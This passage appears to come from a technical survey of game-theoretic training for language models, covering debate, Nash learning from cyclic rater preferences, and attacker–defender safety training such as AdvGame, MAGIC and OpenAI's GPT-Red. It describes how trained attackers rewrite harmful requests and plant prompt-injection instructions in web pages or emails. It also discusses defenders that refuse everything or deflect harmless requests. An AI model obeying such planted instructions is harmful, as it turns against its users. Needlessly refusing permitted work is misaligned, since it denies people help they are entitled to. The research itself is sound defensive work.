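If an argument is not stable, the estimator can still defeat a false claim, but a true claim may also lose, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting answers. The estimates also take a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, or about a billion for ten subclaims, so the method is practical only with a few subclaims at a time.

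The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which some of the authors corrected in a July 2026 revision. The corrected theorem describes the equilibria of the idealised game but does not show that training reaches one, and there are no experiments with language models.

### When preferences form a cycle

Debate uses a judge to find true answers. Engineers more often want answers that people prefer, and they collect comparisons in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. The usual next step is to fit a reward R to these choices, on the assumption that raters prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability

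1 / (1 + e^(−(R(y) − R(y′)))).

The model then learns to give answers with a high reward. This requires a single ranking of the answers, and a group of people may not have one, even if each of them does. Suppose raters rank three answers as follows:

| Share of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | A | B | C |
| **25%** | B | C | A |
| **35%** | C | A | B |

Here 75% of raters prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A), which is impossible.

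An engineer can still fit a reward, but the result depends on which comparisons the raters make. If they compare every pair equally often, A gets the highest reward because it wins the most comparisons. A model that maximises this reward always answers A, although 60% of raters prefer C to A. If the raters compare A with C three times as often as the other pairs, C gets the highest reward, although 65% prefer B to C.

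In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed replacing the reward with a game, in a method they called Nash learning from human feedback. Two policies answer the same question, and each policy's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its answer. The two payoffs add up to 100%, so we can treat the game as zero-sum. Both players have the same options, so the value of the game is 50%. By von Neumann's theorem, there is a policy that guarantees this value, so raters prefer its answers to any other policy's at least half the time.

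To find this policy for the three answers, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. Each single answer loses to one of the others, so the policy has to mix. In equilibrium each answer must win exactly half the time against the mixture. For A, this means

0.5a + 0.75b + 0.4c = 0.5.

Since a + b + c = 1, this simplifies to 0.25b = 0.1c. The same steps for B and C give 0.15c = 0.25a and 0.1a = 0.15b. The solution is a = 30%, b = 20% and c = 50%. No rival policy can do better than a tie against this mixture. If the model instead always answered A, a rival could win 60% of comparisons by always answering C.

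Raters still disagree under the mixture. Whichever answer the model gives, most raters would have preferred one of the others, and people who ask the same question get different answers.

Equilibrium can also be a doubtful goal when preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 49% rank them Y, Z, X. The equilibrium policy always answers X, because 51% of raters prefer it to each other answer, even though the remaining 49% consider it the worst. A reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would favour Y, which every rater ranks first or second.

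Munos and colleagues also penalised policies for moving away from the original model, much as DeepNash penalises departures from a reference strategy. At each step of their algorithm, Nash-MD, the policy improves against a mixture of itself and the original model. They proved that Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game if the policy is a table with a separate probability for every answer. A language model computes the probabilities of all its answers from the same weights, so the proof does not cover it and the algorithm is only an approximation.

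### AdvGame and its unique equilibrium

Developers also train language models against attackers that try to make them give harmful answers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, presents AdvGame, in which the attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender then answers the new version.

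The defender's goal is to help with harmless requests and to steer harmful ones towards safe information. A judge model picks the better of two answers from the defender. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because judge models are less accurate when they score single answers.

Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The game is general-sum because the attacker gets no reward for making the defender produce gibberish, even though gibberish is neither helpful nor a good way to handle a harmful request. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would succeed by eliciting gibberish, which the researchers expected to make its task too easy and the defender less robust.

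Both models pay a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from their original behaviour. Paulus and colleagues argue that this gives the game a unique Nash equilibrium if each model is a table of probabilities. For a given prompt x, the defender's best policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(R(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and R is the defender's reward. The formula does not depend on the attacker's strategy, so we can solve for the defender first and then for the attacker's best reply, which is also unique.

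For example, suppose the original model answers a harmful prompt safely 60% of the time, and safe answers have a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0. The equilibrium defender answers safely 92% of the time with β = 0.5, and 99.997% of the time with β = 0.1, the value used in training. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique but leaves some chance of an unsafe answer.

The argument has a gap because it lets the defender's answer depend on the original request, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses it for each, and we can no longer solve for the defender separately. Requiring rewrites to preserve meaning makes such overlaps less common but does not rule them out. The argument also does not cover neural networks, which use the same weights to answer different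 prompts.

### Sequential play in MAGIC

*MAGIC*, released in February 2026, calls its equilibrium subgame-perfect because the defender must reply optimally to every prompt. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for writing in the required format. The bonus depends only on what the attacker writes, so the game can be treated as zero-sum for the same reason as DUEL.

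The paper proves that at such an equilibrium the defender never gives an unsafe answer, provided that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal. An answer is "safe" if its reward is at least zero. A best reply earns at least as much as the fallback, so it is also safe. The theorem is correct but has little bearing on training, because it assumes that the defender has already found a best reply to every prompt. A separate model supplies the rewards, so a harmful answer counts as safe if that model scores it at zero or above.

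Computing an exact equilibrium is intractable for language models, so *MAGIC* trains the attacker and defender in turn, keeping the other frozen. The researchers tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Because the attacker became harder to improve, they concluded that the game had settled into an equilibrium. But an attacker can also stop improving because its training has stalled, so this test does not measure equilibrium.

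### Helpfulness as part of the payoff

A defender can resist every attack by refusing every request. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a June 2026 Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, prevents this by mixing harmless requests into the defender's training. The defender's reward is 1 minus the attack's score on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. If half the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages about 0.5, while one that scores 0.9 on both kinds averages 0.9.

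Bullwinkel and colleagues also train the attacker alone before training it against the defender. Without this step, the defender tends to dominate, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They compare their set-up to a GAN but prove nothing about equilibrium. The reward curves level off after about 500 steps, but either model might still be able to gain by changing its strategy.

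All three projects trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as a defender. HarmBench, WildJailbreak, DAN and WildGuardTest are collections of harmful prompts, many of them disguised. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests that the model answered:

| Test | AdvGame | *MAGIC* | Bullwinkel and colleagues, larger attacker |
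|---|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench attacks** | 31.6 → 4.7 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 18.8 → 4.7 |
| **WildJailbreak attacks** | 69.6 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 85.9 → 21.2 |
| **DAN attacks** | 36.3 → 10.3 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 39.3 → 24.0 |
| **WildGuardTest attacks** | 38.6 → 1.2 | 36.5 → 2.3 | 23.7 → 1.7 |
| **Harmless requests answered** | 100 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 99.2 → 88.8 |

We can compare figures from before and after training within a project, but not across projects, because the projects used different judges. That is why their "before" figures differ even though they all describe the same model. Bullwinkel and colleagues list AdvGame's published results next to their own, which makes the two sets of results look more comparable than they are.

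Results also depend on the model. AdvGame reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that this model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

### How much the opponent contributes

If the game itself makes the defender safer, the defender should be noticeably less safe when the attacker isn't trained. In AdvGame, keeping the attacker fixed raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5% to 16.6%, but that of HarmBench attacks only from 4.7% to 5.1%. Two other changes raised the HarmBench rate more. It reached 14.1% when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them, and 19.9% when the training examples came from the current models instead of from slowly updated copies of them. These copies approximate the mixed opponent in the algorithm by Munos and colleagues.

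In *MAGIC*, a defender trained without an attacker let through 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% for the full method, but it answered only 49.6% of harmless requests, compared with 96.8%. A defender trained against a frozen attacker also let through 12.7% of attacks, and it answered 91.6% of harmless requests. On this test, training the attacker mainly reduced unnecessary refusals.

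Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training against a stronger attacker made the defender safer. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell to 31.7% after training against an attacker with 7 billion parameters and to 21.2% against one with 14 billion. However, the attackers came to rely on a few approaches, much as a GAN's generator can collapse onto a few images. The researchers suggest this is why the defender remained fairly weak on DAN, whose prompts differ from those used in training. Methods that kept the attacker's choice of words more random did not make its strategies varied again.

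Attacks from outside the training game are a harder test for the defender. Three established automated methods succeeded against AdvGame's Qwen defender in 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% of cases, down from 45.0%, 48.8% and 61.6% before training. The most successful method produces unreadable text, which AdvGame's attacker does not learn to write. Five automated methods succeeded against MAGIC's defender in 11.3% to 54.7% of cases.

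These results give lower bounds on how often a determined attacker would succeed. They do not show whether either pair had reached an equilibrium of its own game, because the outside methods can do things the trained attackers can't, such as trying many prompts in a row.

### GPT-Red

The largest project of this kind is OpenAI's GPT-Red, described in July in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red is an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI trained it with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. According to Wallace and colleagues, this is the largest documented safety training run.

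GPT-Red trains against a population of defenders. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models, it adapted to each, and attacks that worked on one often failed on others. The full run used OpenAI's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. The paper also describes defenders that keep learning during self-play, so the population both preserves old opponents and supplies new ones. Unlike Parallel Nash Memory for GANs, GPT-Red's training does not solve a payoff table to decide how often to use each opponent.

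The rewards are usually asymmetric. The attacker earns a reward if its attack respects the limits on what it may change and achieves its assigned goal. The defender earns one only if it resists the attack and completes the user's original task. If it ignores the planted instructions but fails at the task, neither side has succeeded, so the game is not zero-sum. Like the helpfulness score in the Microsoft study, this rule discourages the defender from becoming useless by stopping work whenever it sees something suspicious. For some simpler attacks, in which a program checks whether the defender broke a rule, the rewards are often symmetric.

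In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether the two sides were improving or only cycling through the same strategies. They ran attackers from each stage of training against defenders from earlier and later stages. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, which is evidence against the cycling that Dalvi and colleagues saw with spam filters. Defenders trained alongside the attackers also became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

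OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time:

- **Held-out attacks and tasks.** The researchers trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on each of these tests, and 89% on the best.
- **New attacks by GPT-Red.** In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded.
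- **Attacks by people.** GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in that competition's collection, after the researchers corrected one grading error.
- **Direct attacks in chat.** On one difficult category, robustness was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, an older model trained without GPT-Red.

GPT-5.6 may be more exploitable than the 4% figure suggests, because GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A harder test, like the one KataGo failed, would be to continue training GPT-Red against a frozen copy of GPT-5.6 and measure how far the success rate rises.

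Wallace and colleagues do not prove or measure an equilibrium, and their plans do not depend on reaching one. They expect each more robust model to provide better training for the next attacker, which would then help train the next model. They write that robustness "remains far from solved", and that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or span several messages.
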